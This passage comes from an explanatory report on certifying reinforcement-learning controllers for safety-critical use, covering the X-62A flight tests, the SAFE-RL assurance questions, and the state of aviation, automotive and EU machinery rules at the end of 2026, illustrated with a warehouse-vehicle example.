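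The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme. They probably could not have worked this fast if each version had needed full certification, so the X-62A is good evidence that trusted fallbacks make rapid development possible. It is weak evidence about accident rates, because even 21 flights without an accident would support only a rate below about 13% per flight. Nobody needed the switch during the dogfights, so they provide no information about how often a pilot would have used it too late. The flights were also experiments with trained crews who, unlike packers in a warehouse, had agreed to the risk and could take over.

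### Questions instead of claims

Before approaching an assessor, the company could look for gaps in its own argument. Dearstyne and colleagues developed SAFE-RL for this purpose. It resembles a safety case, with ten subgoals grouped under three goals: readiness for the real world, risk management, and human control. But each subgoal has questions where a safety case would have claims, because the team thinks people who set out to support a claim tend to find support for it.

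One question is whether the system can detect that the agent is in a situation outside its training. Three RL specialists answered it for systems they had worked on, two involving drones and one involving small ground vehicles. One described a statistical measure of how far new observations lie from the training data. Another admitted to having no complete answer and wrote that the drone could detect problems "assuming we do have some sort of anomaly detection already onboard". This answer was useful because it showed, without physical testing, that anomaly detection was only assumed, whereas a conventional safety case might well have stated that it was in place.

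All three respondents had helped to shape the framework, so the trial doesn't show how well it would work for an outside team. The questions also cover mechanisms more than performance. One subgoal requires automatic overrides and failsafes, and the warehouse company could truthfully answer that it has a shield, whether that shield misses one command in 100 or one in a million. SAFE-RL therefore seems most useful early on, for finding missing safeguards. Once those are added, someone still has to measure their reliability.

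### The rules at the end of 2026

No aviation regulator has binding rules written for RL, but several documents are on the way.

| Document | Status | Bearing on RL |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 | Leaves RL for later |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Adds RL; not binding |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due December 31, 2026 | First release covers levels C and D |
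| RL gap analysis for ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due June 30, 2027 | Examines where the standard falls short for RL |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Active | Can bound any unassured function |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Covers AI in road vehicles generally |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 20, 2027 | Special treatment of self-evolving safety functions |

NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them, and EASA intends to extend it to RL later (Unmanned Airspace, *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*). As of September, EASA had not yet responded to comments on the proposal or issued a second one, which will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares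 for More AI in the Cockpit*).

EASA covers RL in its concept paper, which is guidance that shows developers what the agency may eventually require. The 2024 edition applied only to machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, where AI assists people or teams up with them. In its announcement of Proposed Issue 03, EASA (2026) adds RL, symbolic AI and Level 3, "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent. A warehouse vehicle that drives itself using RL would be at Level 3, so the 2024 edition would have excluded it both for using RL and for its level of automation.

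People associate the new edition with a "net safety benefit," an idea described in mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary. As described there, EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failures. EASA's announcement does not mention this. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) acknowledges that some AI applications demonstrably improve safety, but it offers no reduction in return and insists that AI cannot lower safety expectations. A developer should not plan on the reduction until it appears in an adopted text.

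The idea has some merit, because ordinary certification considers the effects of a system's failure but not the accidents the system prevents. But a one-level reduction is large. Under DO-178C, going from level B to level C removes only 7 of 69 objectives but cuts independent checks from 18 to 5, and those checks would help make a claimed benefit believable. Pilots are also likely to object. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, as saying that the label "AI" does not make a lower level of control or understanding possible or necessary.

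The industry standard has been delayed. The joint committee's slides from August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists December 31, 2026 for the standard and June 30, 2027 for the report on RL. That report is a gap analysis and won't give applicants a method of compliance. Any standard for RL would have to come after it, so for the next few years bounding the policy looks like the more realistic way to get an RL controller into an aircraft.

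ISO/PAS 8800 extends the car industry's safety standards on faults and intended functionality to components that use AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It provides a framework for the safety argument, but each developer still has to find the evidence for a particular policy.

If the company operates in the EU, the EU's rules matter most for the warehouse. The Machinery Regulation's strictest category covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines that contain such systems to ensure safety functions. An independent body must assess these products; the manufacturer can't declare them safe on its own. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct them at any time.

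A policy that kept learning in service and was responsible for not hitting people would clearly fall into this category. A frozen policy is harder to classify, because its behaviour was learned but no longer changes. The company can largely avoid the question by having a conventional scanner and shield perform the safety function, while the policy only chooses the route and speed within their limits. There is then a good case that no learned component ensures safety. That case would fail if the company's own budget gave the policy credit for erring only once in 100 hours, because an assessor could fairly say that the policy then contributes to the safety function. To keep the policy out of that function entirely, the company would have to assume that the policy may err at any time and show that the shield alone meets the tolerable rate.
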